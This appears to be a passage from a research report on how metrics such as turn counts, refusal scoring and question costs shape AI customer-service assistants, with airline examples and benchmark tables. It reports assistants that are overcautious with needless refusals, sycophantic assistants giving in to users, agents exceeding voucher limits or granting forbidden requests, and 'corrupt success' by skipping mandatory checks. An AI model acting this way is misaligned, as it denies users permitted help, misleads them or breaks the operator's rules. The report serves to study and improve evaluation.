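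A team that treated shorter conversations as better would rank the four models in exactly the wrong order. Gemini had the shortest conversations because it gave in soonest, and GPT-5.6 Terra had the longest because it held out best. But the test's design guarantees that giving in shortens the conversation. With real users, holding firm might add few turns, because they might accept the correction after one explanation or get bored and leave.

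### Conversation length after agreement

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment comes closest to measuring the effect of agreement on length, because people were randomly assigned to an assistant. Across about 5,000 conversations with each, people sent an average of 4.6 messages to the ordinary assistant and 4.4 to the more sycophantic one. With so many conversations, the difference is probably real, and its direction matches the proposed mechanism. A team that chose the assistant with fewer messages per conversation would have chosen the more sycophantic one, which people found less useful.

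But the difference is only about 4%, and the experiment limited how much conversation length could vary. People had to chat for at least two and a half minutes, the conversation stopped after four, and those who were most engaged and on topic earned a bonus. Conversations averaged three minutes with both assistants. Both assistants also agreed with people to some degree, one more than the other, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when an assistant disagrees.

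The sycophantic conversations may have been shorter mainly because the assistant asked fewer questions, rather than because it disagreed less. In the sample transcripts, the ordinary assistant often ended its replies with a question, such as how the person would feel if their shares fell by 15%, while the more sycophantic one tended to end with reassurance. One person was deciding how many tedious counting jobs to take on. After the assistant had twice praised the idea of doing fewer, the person wrote "ok thank you" and asked nothing more.

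Some psychological evidence suggests that affirmation makes people feel finished. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. Those who used the sycophantic assistant felt more strongly that they had talked it through enough. The effect was small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation.

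In another experiment from the same research, however, 500 people had three turns each with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic assistant was the choice of 54.6%. People may feel they have said enough about one problem but still want to bring the next one to the same assistant. In that case, agreement would shorten each task but increase overall use.

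Flattery can also come with invitations to continue. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines Reddit posts about ChatGPT. One user with health anxiety complained that the chatbot provided illness statistics without question, then made things worse by offering to do more. Others said that praise at the start of each reply got in the way of the answer, which adds reading but no turns. The researchers searched for posts about sycophancy, so these complaints show what can happen but not how often.

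Cheng and colleagues fixed their live conversations at eight turns, so they couldn't measure whether agreement affected length. The research on personal problems also included a three-week study with sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, in which each session could last from 7 to 20 turns. Its main text doesn't report the average length for each assistant, though the data should allow that comparison.

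No published study appears to compare how long conversations last after an assistant agrees and after it disagrees, with users free to stop when they like. The claim that turn counts reward sycophancy is plausible but largely untested. The evidence that effort scores reward it is somewhat stronger, because people who picked the sycophantic assistant were more likely to call their choice the easiest to talk to than people who picked the challenging one. But those participants didn't rate their effort on a task, and an assistant that is easy to talk to may still leave them with more work later.

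Simply comparing conversations in a company's logs where the assistant agreed with those where it objected would be misleading, because assistants mostly object when something is wrong with a request, and those conversations would probably run longer anyway. To isolate the effect, the company would have to choose at random whether the assistant raises a justified objection, and then count any later conversations about the same task. For an expensive flight change, that would mean withholding a warning from some customers, so such a test is practical only where mistakes do little harm.

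## Refusal: how a declined request is scored

An assistant that objects to a request may still carry it out if the user insists, but a refusal leaves the task undone. The assistant's score then depends heavily on how the company records refusals.

### Ten conversations under five rules

Suppose ten travelers write to an airline's AI assistant. Six have simple requests that take four turns each. Two have hard but legitimate requests, such as rebooking a family after a missed connection, that take ten turns each. Of the last two, one wants to change a stranger's booking and the other wants a refund on a nonrefundable ticket. The assistant should decline both. Declining takes two turns, and carrying out either request takes four.

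Suppose an assistant is given ten tasks, eight legitimate and two forbidden. A careful assistant completes the eight and declines the two, a compliant one completes all ten, and an evasive one declines the forbidden tasks and the hard legitimate ones.

The airline could record a refusal as a failed task. It could treat it as a conversation that never finished and enter the maximum number of turns, here 30, which is the cap that *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) uses in customer service tests. It could also leave refusals out, or count them as successes, with or without checking that the assistant was right to refuse. These are the success rates and average turns:

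| How the airline records a refusal | Careful | Compliant | Evasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed task | 80%, 4.8 turns | 100%, 5.2 turns | 60%, 3.2 turns |
| Failed task at the 30-turn limit | 80%, 10.4 | 100%, 5.2 | 60%, 14.4 |
| Left out | 100%, 5.5 | 100%, 5.2 | 100%, 4.0 |
| Always a success | 100%, 4.8 | 100%, 5.2 | 100%, 3.2 |
| Success only if the request should be declined | 100%, 4.8 | 80%, 5.2 | 80%, 3.2 |

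Only under the last rule does the airline count a forbidden request as a failure when the assistant carries it out.

Recording refusals as failures rewards compliance, because the compliant assistant gets a perfect success rate. Counting only turns slightly favors the careful assistant, since refusals are short, but recording each refusal as the maximum number of turns reverses that. *Beyond IVR* (2026) warns of a similar problem in tests of customer service agents. An agent can break the company's rules by going straight to approval and giving customers what they want, and a test that checks only goal completion won't catch it.

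Leaving refusals out rewards an assistant for declining hard requests. The evasive assistant keeps a perfect success rate and averages 4.0 turns, compared with 5.5 for the careful one, because only its six simple tasks remain in the average. Counting every refusal as a success is even worse, since an assistant that declined all ten requests would score 100% with an average of two turns.

Only the last rule gives the careful assistant the highest success rate, but somebody has to decide which requests the assistant should decline. The compliant and evasive assistants also tie at 80%, so the airline needs separate figures for forbidden requests carried out and legitimate requests declined.

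The same is true of training rewards. The benchmark reward described earlier gives 20 points for success and subtracts 1 per turn. If the system records a forbidden refund as a success, granting it in four turns earns 16 points and declining it in two earns −2. If the system scores both correctly, granting it earns −4 and declining it earns 18. A correct refusal would then have to take 24 turns to score as low as granting the refund in four. With a penalty this small, the definition of success affects the reward far more than the number of turns does.

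### Whether refusals end conversations

Refusals often shorten real conversations. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated this effect using the randomness in models' replies. The same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, so Kireyev compared what users did next in each case, using risky requests from two public collections of chatbot conversations. In 7 of the 13 comparisons with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other 6 showed no clear effect.

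A simple comparison of logs can greatly exaggerate how much a refusal discourages users from continuing, because people who send risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the reply. With Koala-13b, an early open model, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal. Once Kireyev adjusted for the request, the difference fell to 3 points, which could be chance.

In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the request. A refusal can therefore add turns or reduce them, depending on whether the user persists.

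### How users rate refusals

Developers use approval ratings in preference training, so these ratings, though a separate metric from turns, can affect how often a model refuses. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) examined 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people saw replies from two models and voted for the better one or declared a tie. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% overall and 4% against ordinary answers. Refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to live data, won 16%.

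Part of this penalty is probably deserved. OpenAI's moderation tool found no problem with 70% of the prompts that models had declined on ethical grounds, which included lighthearted jokes and cheating in video games. But even when the tool flagged the prompt, ethical refusals won only 11% of the time, compared with 7% when it didn't. Longer refusals did better, perhaps because they gave reasons or alternatives.

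Experiments that vary the wording of refusals give stronger evidence about what makes them easier to accept. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, 480 people played users with harmless or harmful motives and rated replies that ranged from a flat refusal to full help. They preferred full help even when their assigned motive was harmful. Among replies that withheld something, they liked partial compliance best. It lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Yet reward models often ranked partial compliance last, so training on their scores would discourage the kind of refusal that people mind least.

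Partial compliance hides a refusal, so a traveler who receives general information about refunds may not realize that the airline has said no. The traveler could then give a good rating because of this misunderstanding, and may have to write again.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals with wrong answers. Each of 599 people rated 18 replies to factual questions, some correct and some false. Most participants also saw two or four refusals. People rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones, but still found them more satisfying than refusals.

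Explaining the refusal helped only when refusals were rare. With two refusals in 18 replies, adding a short reason, such as that the system had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. Refusing some questions also didn't make people think the system's other answers were more accurate. These refusals were about missing knowledge, not forbidden requests, but the results suggest that a team selecting for satisfaction could end up with a model that guesses instead of declining when it lacks the information to answer.

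### When doing nothing is the right answer

Agent benchmarks give credit for some refusals. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and has to follow a written policy while reading and changing a database. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one. If a customer asks for a ticket change that the policy forbids, the correct database is the original one, so an agent that refuses and changes nothing matches it.

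An agent that does nothing leaves the database in the same state as one that correctly declines a request. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that deliberately impossible tasks made up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. An agent that returned only empty replies passed them all, so it scored 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent running on GPT-4o. WebArena, a test of web agents, had a similar flaw, because its language-model judge accepted empty replies to tasks with no valid answer.

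Other τ-bench tasks rewarded over-compliance. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. Some of the dropped tasks had answer keys that required cancellations the policy forbids, so an agent that correctly refused would have failed. *SABER* (2025) also found contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks and released a corrected version.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, used the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, which also checks what the agent communicated. They separated tasks in which the agent must refuse from those in which it must act, and tested GPT-5.4 with several safeguards. These are the success rates on the 50 airline tasks:

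| Safeguard | Must refuse (24 tasks) | Must act (26 tasks) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% | 64.0% |
| ToolGuard | 96.9% | 21.2% | 57.5% |
| PolicyGuard | 100.0% | 44.2% | 71.0% |
| PolicyGuide | 97.9% | 58.7% | 77.5% |

ToolGuard, which checks proposed actions with fixed code, made the agent better at refusing but halved its success on tasks that required action. PolicyGuide, which tracks the whole procedure and alerts the agent to the missing step, improved both refusal and task success. Preventing forbidden actions therefore doesn't have to mean completing fewer legitimate tasks.

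An overall score can hide poor refusals if few tasks call for one. Only 7 of the 114 retail tasks do, so an agent that approved every forbidden request would lose at most about 6 points. Averages over single attempts can also hide inconsistent refusals. Without a safeguard, the agent handled only 75% of the airline tasks that required a refusal correctly on all four attempts, so a refused customer who starts a new conversation may get a different answer.

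### Needless refusals

A needless refusal is a failure. If an assistant wrongly tells a traveler that a ticket can't be changed, the traveler has to rephrase the request, argue or phone the airline. An effort score should get worse when this happens. A turn count reflects the problem only if the traveler keeps trying with the assistant.

*SteerBench-Work* (2026) measures both errors together by having models decide whether to go ahead with an action or hold back. The models were too cautious far more often than too permissive, holding back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead and going ahead in only 1.0% of those where they should have held back. Nearly half of the 106 scenarios test specifically for needless caution, so 28.1% isn't the rate to expect in everyday use. The overall score should be compared with the 52.8% a model would earn by always going ahead.

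Rates of needless refusal vary widely between tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models declined 0.4 to 2.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, an older collection, and 15.2 to 45.2% of those in the newer FalseReject. The models declined 59.7 to 98.4% of requests in collections of harmful prompts. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses prompts about biological research, three models declined more than half of the legitimate requests.

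Some refusals come from a separate filter, not the model. On OR-Bench-Hard, another set of harmless requests, the filter accounted for 73.7% of Claude Opus 5's needless refusals. Training the model with a turn penalty wouldn't directly change what the filter blocks.

### Policy under customer pressure

Models that are too cautious about risky actions may still give in to complaining customers. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. Simulated customers complained about late, damaged or incorrect food orders. The agent could offer a voucher, but was supposed to do so in fewer than 30% of conversations.

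Four large models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2, offered a voucher in 70 to 94% of conversations, yet average customer satisfaction was still only 1.7 to 2.3 out of 5. The models clearly exceeded the voucher budget, but because the budget limits only the total, the results don't show which vouchers were unjustified.

Gao and colleagues also trained a small model using the simulated customers' satisfaction and ratings of the quality of each reply. They varied how much the reward charged for vouchers:

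| Charge for a voucher | Conversations with a voucher | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| Fixed | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| Adjusted during training to meet the limit | 30.8% | 2.74 |

Without a charge, the model overspent. With the adjustable charge, its spending came close to the limit and customers were slightly more satisfied, so refusing more vouchers didn't necessarily make the service worse. However, these customers were simulated, and real ones may be harder to placate.

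Pressure can also come from the task itself. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) found that longer tasks and unreliable tools made agents break more of the constraints on travel plans, even though nobody was trying to manipulate the agents.

The Meituan experiment is the closest to a direct test of how a metric affects refusals, but it varied the cost of a concession, not the penalty for a turn. No published study appears to have trained or selected otherwise identical assistants with different weights on turns or user effort and compared how often they refuse. The direction of the effect is also hard to predict. A turn penalty could encourage refusals if they make users leave early, but discourage them if users argue or the company records every refusal as a failure.

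## Measures that separate useful questions from wasted ones

A turn count treats a question that prevents a mistake the same as one the user has already answered. PPP's effort categories and ClarEval's adjusted recall partly separate the two. Newer measures score what the whole conversation achieved, rate each question, or check for necessary questions the assistant never asked.

### Regret against a reference policy

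RegretBench, which Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, gives an assistant a request with several possible meanings, such as "Where is the City-County Building?" A simulated user has one of those meanings in mind, chosen at random, and the assistant can ask up to five questions before answering. It asks in its own words, and software works out which missing detail each question is about (here, the city). The score for the conversation is

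Reward = correct intent − interaction cost − penalties

The assistant earns 1 for finding the intended meaning and 0 otherwise. The interaction cost is a fixed weight times the number of tokens the assistant produces. The assistant also loses points if it asks a question that doesn't help tell the meanings apart, keeps asking after the meaning is clear, or reaches the limit without answering.

Regret is the reward of a reference policy minus the reward of the model. The reference policy is a planner that works with the same possible meanings, questions and costs. Normalized regret divides this by the reference policy's advantage over the best immediate answer, so 0 means as good as the reference and 1 means no better than answering immediately. Here are five of the 16 results on factual questions:

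| Model | Correct meaning | Questions asked | Reward | Normalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.24 | 8.75 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.00 | 0.27 | 1.02 |

A team that minimized questions would choose K2-V2, which almost never asked and was right least often. Accuracy alone isn't enough either, because GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout were about equally accurate even though Scout asked nearly twice as many questions.

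The interaction cost is a poor measure of the user's work. K2-Think V2's interaction cost was about 20 times Scout's, though it asked only about twice as many questions, so most of the difference came from how much text it produced. A short question adds almost nothing to the interaction cost, even if a traveler has to search through old emails to answer it.

A wrong answer also earns 0 instead of a negative score, which favors models that guess. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, earned 0.61 with 73.2% of meanings correct, while Scout earned 0.44. Scout would overtake it if each wrong answer lost more than about 2.7 points, meaning that a mistake did 2.7 times as much harm as a right answer did good. Ta and colleagues acknowledge that extra confirmation may be preferable when the stakes are high. Making every meaning equally likely, however, favors asking, because real users often mean the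 most common one.

Reward also depends on how the simulated user behaves. With cooperative users, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick earned almost the same reward (0.57 and 0.56). With users who sometimes contradicted themselves, Qwen's reward fell to 0.40 and Maverick's to 0.49.

### What a question costs the user

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, put the cost on the user's side. Their attention cost is

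Attention cost = Σ [1 + effort + avoidability], summed over the agent's questions

Each question carries a penalty of 1 + effort + avoidability, which ranges from 1 to 3 units. Effort is 1 − r/20, where r rates how easy the question is to read and answer, from 0 to 20. Avoidability is 1 − v/10, where v rates how worthwhile the question is, from 0 to 10. A language model gives both ratings without access to the user's reply or the outcome. A question gets a high v only if the task requires the answer, the user can supply it, and it is neither in the conversation nor possible to look up. A question with r = 16 and v = 8 has a penalty of 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4.

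Two professional annotators read 120 pairs of conversations to check this against human judgment. In the half where both conversations had the same number of questions, 75% of the answers that picked one as more tiring picked the one with the higher attention cost. The value rating alone predicted these choices almost as well (73.6%), while the effort rating alone did little better than chance (57.3%). Pointless questions, rather than long ones, seem to have made conversations tiring. In the other half, where the counts differed, annotators found the conversation with more questions more tiring only 62.5% of the time.

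The check was small, and the researchers chose equal-count pairs whose costs differed by at least half a unit. The annotators only read the conversations, so their answers may differ from those of customers who had to take part.

This measure does not penalize an agent for verifying a customer's identity or getting confirmation before a change when company policy requires it, unless the same message also contains an optional question. Without this exemption, an agent could improve its score by skipping a required check. But the exempt exchanges still take up the user's time, and there were more of them (3.44 per session) than optional questions (2.84) when agents could ask freely.

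### Question budgets and the break-even value

Zhang and colleagues then limited agents to one, two or three optional questions per session. Once an agent had used up its budget, the software blocked further optional questions and instructed it to continue with what it knew. The researchers tested eight models on retail, airline and telecom customer service and on online shopping, with simulated users who gave details only when asked. These are the averages, compared with unlimited questions:

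| Questions allowed | Attention cost saved | Saved if required exchanges also count | Total reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 38% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 27% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 17% | 94% | 80% |

Share of total reward makes question budgets look better than they are, because agents that asked no optional questions still earned 35.4 of the 49.4 points (72%) that agents with unlimited questions earned. Limiting agents to one question lost about half of the reward that asking had added. The loss was roughly four fifths in the airline tasks, although that estimate is very uncertain. It was only 7% in online shopping, partly because an agent can ask about size, color and price in one message.

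Models also differed in how much they gained from their questions. On telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Across all four services, a three-question limit lowered GPT-6 Astra's score by 0.1 points and GPT-4.1's by 4.1. Instructing agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention cost by only 16%.

Whether a budget is worthwhile depends on how much users value their attention. The break-even value is

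λ* = (reward without the budget − reward with it) / (attention cost without it − attention cost with it)

The three-question budget lowered the reward by 2.8 points and the attention cost from 4.42 units to 2.84, so λ* is about 1.8 points per unit. A user who would give up more than 1.8 points of reward to avoid one unit of attention cost is better off with the budget. On a task that either succeeds or fails, one point is one percentage point in the chance of success.

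The budget saves about 56 units of attention for each additional failure, or just under an hour of users' time if a unit takes a minute. This could be a good trade when a failure means rewriting an email, but not when it means a $500 fee for changing the wrong flight. The reward is zero for every failure, however much harm it does. As in the ask-or-guess inequality, any additional loss from failure raises the value of asking. If a failure does four times as much harm as a success does good, the break-even value rises fivefold, to about 9 points per unit.

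A hard budget can also cause over-compliance. If an agent has asked its last question and still doesn't know which flight to change, it is instructed to proceed using defaults and its own judgment. A team could instead let the agent stop without acting, or exempt all questions asked before an irreversible change. The experiments didn't compare these alternatives.

### Questions the agent never asked

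Attention cost applies only to questions that an agent asks, so it doesn't penalize failing to ask a necessary one. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) has a similar gap. It measures how often an agent's questions are the right ones and how often they then lead to progress, but neither measure counts the times the agent should have asked and didn't.

Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *iPrefBench*, addressed this by labeling every missing detail in 130 phone tasks. If a user writes "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in the user's history, but only the user can supply the time and the number of guests. The two measures are:

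Recall = user-only details the agent asked about / all user-only details

Precision = user-only details the agent asked about / all its requests for information

A repeated request or one for something already in the history lowers precision. Ning and colleagues tested seven agents, then had two of them look for gaps and ask about them before starting work:

| Agent | Recall | Precision | Tasks fully correct |
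|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.2% | 65.8% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.7% | 60.4% | 39.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, looking for gaps first | 85.0% | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 21.2% | 70.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B, looking for gaps first | 69.0% | 60.9% | 35.4% |

With the extra step, more than half of Claude Sonnet 5's requests were unnecessary, but the model completed many more tasks correctly, so a team that looked only at precision would have rejected the better version.

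Requiring questions didn't help in *PersonaCUABench*, probably because its simulated users often invented details, while those in iPrefBench almost always gave answers that matched the task. Li and colleagues found that runs with a conflicting answer averaged 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the others.

Zhang and colleagues' results show why question ratings should be considered alongside recall. They built an agent that checked each proposed question against its memory of the user's earlier answers. Under the same budgets, the check cut attention cost by another 13%, and the agent's questions got higher value ratings. But in the shopping tasks, the agent obtained only 22.6% of the shopper's unstated requirements, compared with 28.3% without the check. It had blocked useful questions because it mistook the options on a product page for the shopper's preferences. For example, it treated a list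 of available waist sizes as if it showed which size the shopper wanted.

An agent can also save the user's time by looking things up. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to decide what to look for next. In simulated retail service, it completed 13 to 17 percentage points more tasks than a model 15 times its size, and customers sent 1.6 to 1.8 fewer follow-up messages. Levy and colleagues consider the message count together with task success, because customers may also send fewer messages when an agent gives up.

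### Three assistants with the same turn count

Suppose a traveler has flights to Lisbon and Madrid, writes "move my flight to Friday", and means the Lisbon flight. Three assistants each ask one question, get a reply and confirm a change:

- The direct assistant asks "Lisbon or Madrid?" and moves the Lisbon flight.
- The hasty assistant asks "Are you sure you want Friday?" and moves the Madrid flight.
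- The long-winded assistant asks for the booking number, the fare type and the destination, then moves the Lisbon flight. The airline already has the first two on file.

For regret, suppose each token costs 0.001 and an irrelevant question costs 0.1. The direct and hasty assistants use 40 tokens each and the long-winded one uses 120. The reference policy does as well as the direct assistant. For attention cost, suppose the judge gives the direct question r = 18 and v = 10, the hasty one r = 20 and v = 0, and the long-winded one r = 6 and v = 6. With these invented numbers, the scores are:

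| Measure | Direct | Hasty | Long-winded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Recorded as done | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret (lower is better) | 0 | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Attention cost (lower is better) | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Recall | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Precision | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Turns including a six-turn repair | 4 | 10 | 4 |

The hasty assistant scores slightly better than the long-winded one on attention cost alone, even though it moved the wrong flight. If the airline's policy required that confirmation, the hasty assistant's attention cost would be zero, the best of the three assistants. Regret, recall and precision rank the assistants sensibly, but calculating these measures requires somebody to know what the traveler needed.

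### Judges, simulated users and weights

The judge that rated questions for Zhang and colleagues, an OpenAI model, agreed with human annotators on question value 90% of the time. Grok 4.6, a judge from another company, agreed 77% of the time when given the same instructions. The memory review clearly improved question value in the OpenAI judge's ratings, but the improvement in Grok's ratings was much smaller and could be chance. The OpenAI judge also favored OpenAI models' questions slightly more than people did when rating readability. This matters less for comparing two versions of the same assistant than for comparing different companies' models.

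People don't always agree on what makes a good question either. Levy and colleagues' two raters mostly agreed on whether a question asked for information the request had left out, but they agreed on which of two questions was better only 68% of the time.

Simulated users can make an assistant look better than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared 451 people playing customers in 165 airline and retail tasks with 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, which tended to reveal more at once and complain less. In an example from *UserProxyBench* (2026), the simulated user volunteers a phone number before the agent asks, which removes the step the task was meant to test. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026), which also compared simulated users with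 real participants, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user.

Such differences can reverse a conclusion. The memory review raised GPT-6 Astra's reward by 11.7 points under a one-question budget when simulated users disclosed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points under the benchmarks' original instructions for users.

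Any measure that combines task success with the burden on the user needs weights. Zhang and colleagues gave effort and avoidability equal weight before collecting human judgments, and budgets still reduced the burden when they counted only questions. The value of a unit of attention relative to a failed task is harder to settle, because it depends on the user and the stakes. Reporting the break-even value, rather than a single score that hides this choice, shows a team what value it would have to place on attention to prefer one version over another.

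### A test plan for a product team

A team can combine these measures into a release test. Researchers or companies have tried parts of this plan, but no published study has tested all of it together:

| Part of the plan | Already tried | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Count repairs across sessions | Call centers count repeat calls | Using total turns, including repairs, to choose an AI assistant |
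| Audit completed tasks | Researchers have audited successes on benchmarks | Blocking a release because of the audit |
| Report turns beside wrong completions | Benchmarks report task success beside question counts | Doing this for live users, with repairs included |
| Protect justified questions | Simulations measure recall and precision | Requiring a minimum recall for release |
| Protect justified objections | Benchmarks test whether models hold a correct position | Using justified objections as a guardrail |
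| Protect justified refusals | Benchmarks separate tasks to refuse from tasks to complete | Using both rates as guardrails |

To count repairs, the airline should keep each traveler on one version of the assistant and add up all contact about a booking, including phone calls, until the flight leaves. Someone should read a sample of the repeat contacts to separate repairs from travelers trying again after a correct refusal.

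The audit should start with a random sample of tasks recorded as done. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged 33% of the benchmark's recorded successes to be failures or only partial successes. They also judged 71% of its recorded failures to be successes, so the team should audit some recorded failures too. The survey had a separate answer for tasks that policy didn't allow, a distinction that a pass-or-fail label can't show.

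Auditors should record the result and the procedure separately. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one broken procedural rule in 48 of 58 customer service conversations with perfect scores. Many of these violations were minor, such as sending the customer a message and running a command in the same step. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls it "corrupt success" when an agent reaches the right result by breaking a mandatory rule, such as one requiring an identity check. An airline should object to such a result even though the traveler might be happy with it.

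An audit of 400 tasks would estimate a 5% rate of wrong completions to within about 2 percentage points. Reliably detecting a rise from 5% to 7% between two versions would take about 2,200 audited tasks per version. The team can audit a larger share of expensive or irreversible actions, as long as it corrects for the oversampling when estimating the overall rate.

The report should show turns, wrong completions and unfinished tasks side by side. Suppose a new version saves 0.8 turns per task but adds one wrong completion per 100 tasks. That is one more mistake for every 80 turns saved, and somebody who understands the consequences of those mistakes should decide whether that is acceptable.

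For the guardrails, the team can write pairs of similar requests where the assistant should interrupt for only one. The traveler might have two bookings or one, a change might cost more or less than a new ticket, and a booking might belong to a stranger or to the traveler. Reviewers should agree on the right reply before seeing any model's answer. The team can then measure justified questions, objections and refusals separately from needless ones.

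A new version should pass only if the test rules out a decline larger than a limit set in advance, such as 2 percentage points. The team should run the requests with both forthcoming and reluctant simulated users, then repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. It should also keep adding new cases from the audits, because an assistant tuned repeatedly on the same requests may learn when to interrupt on those requests but not on others.
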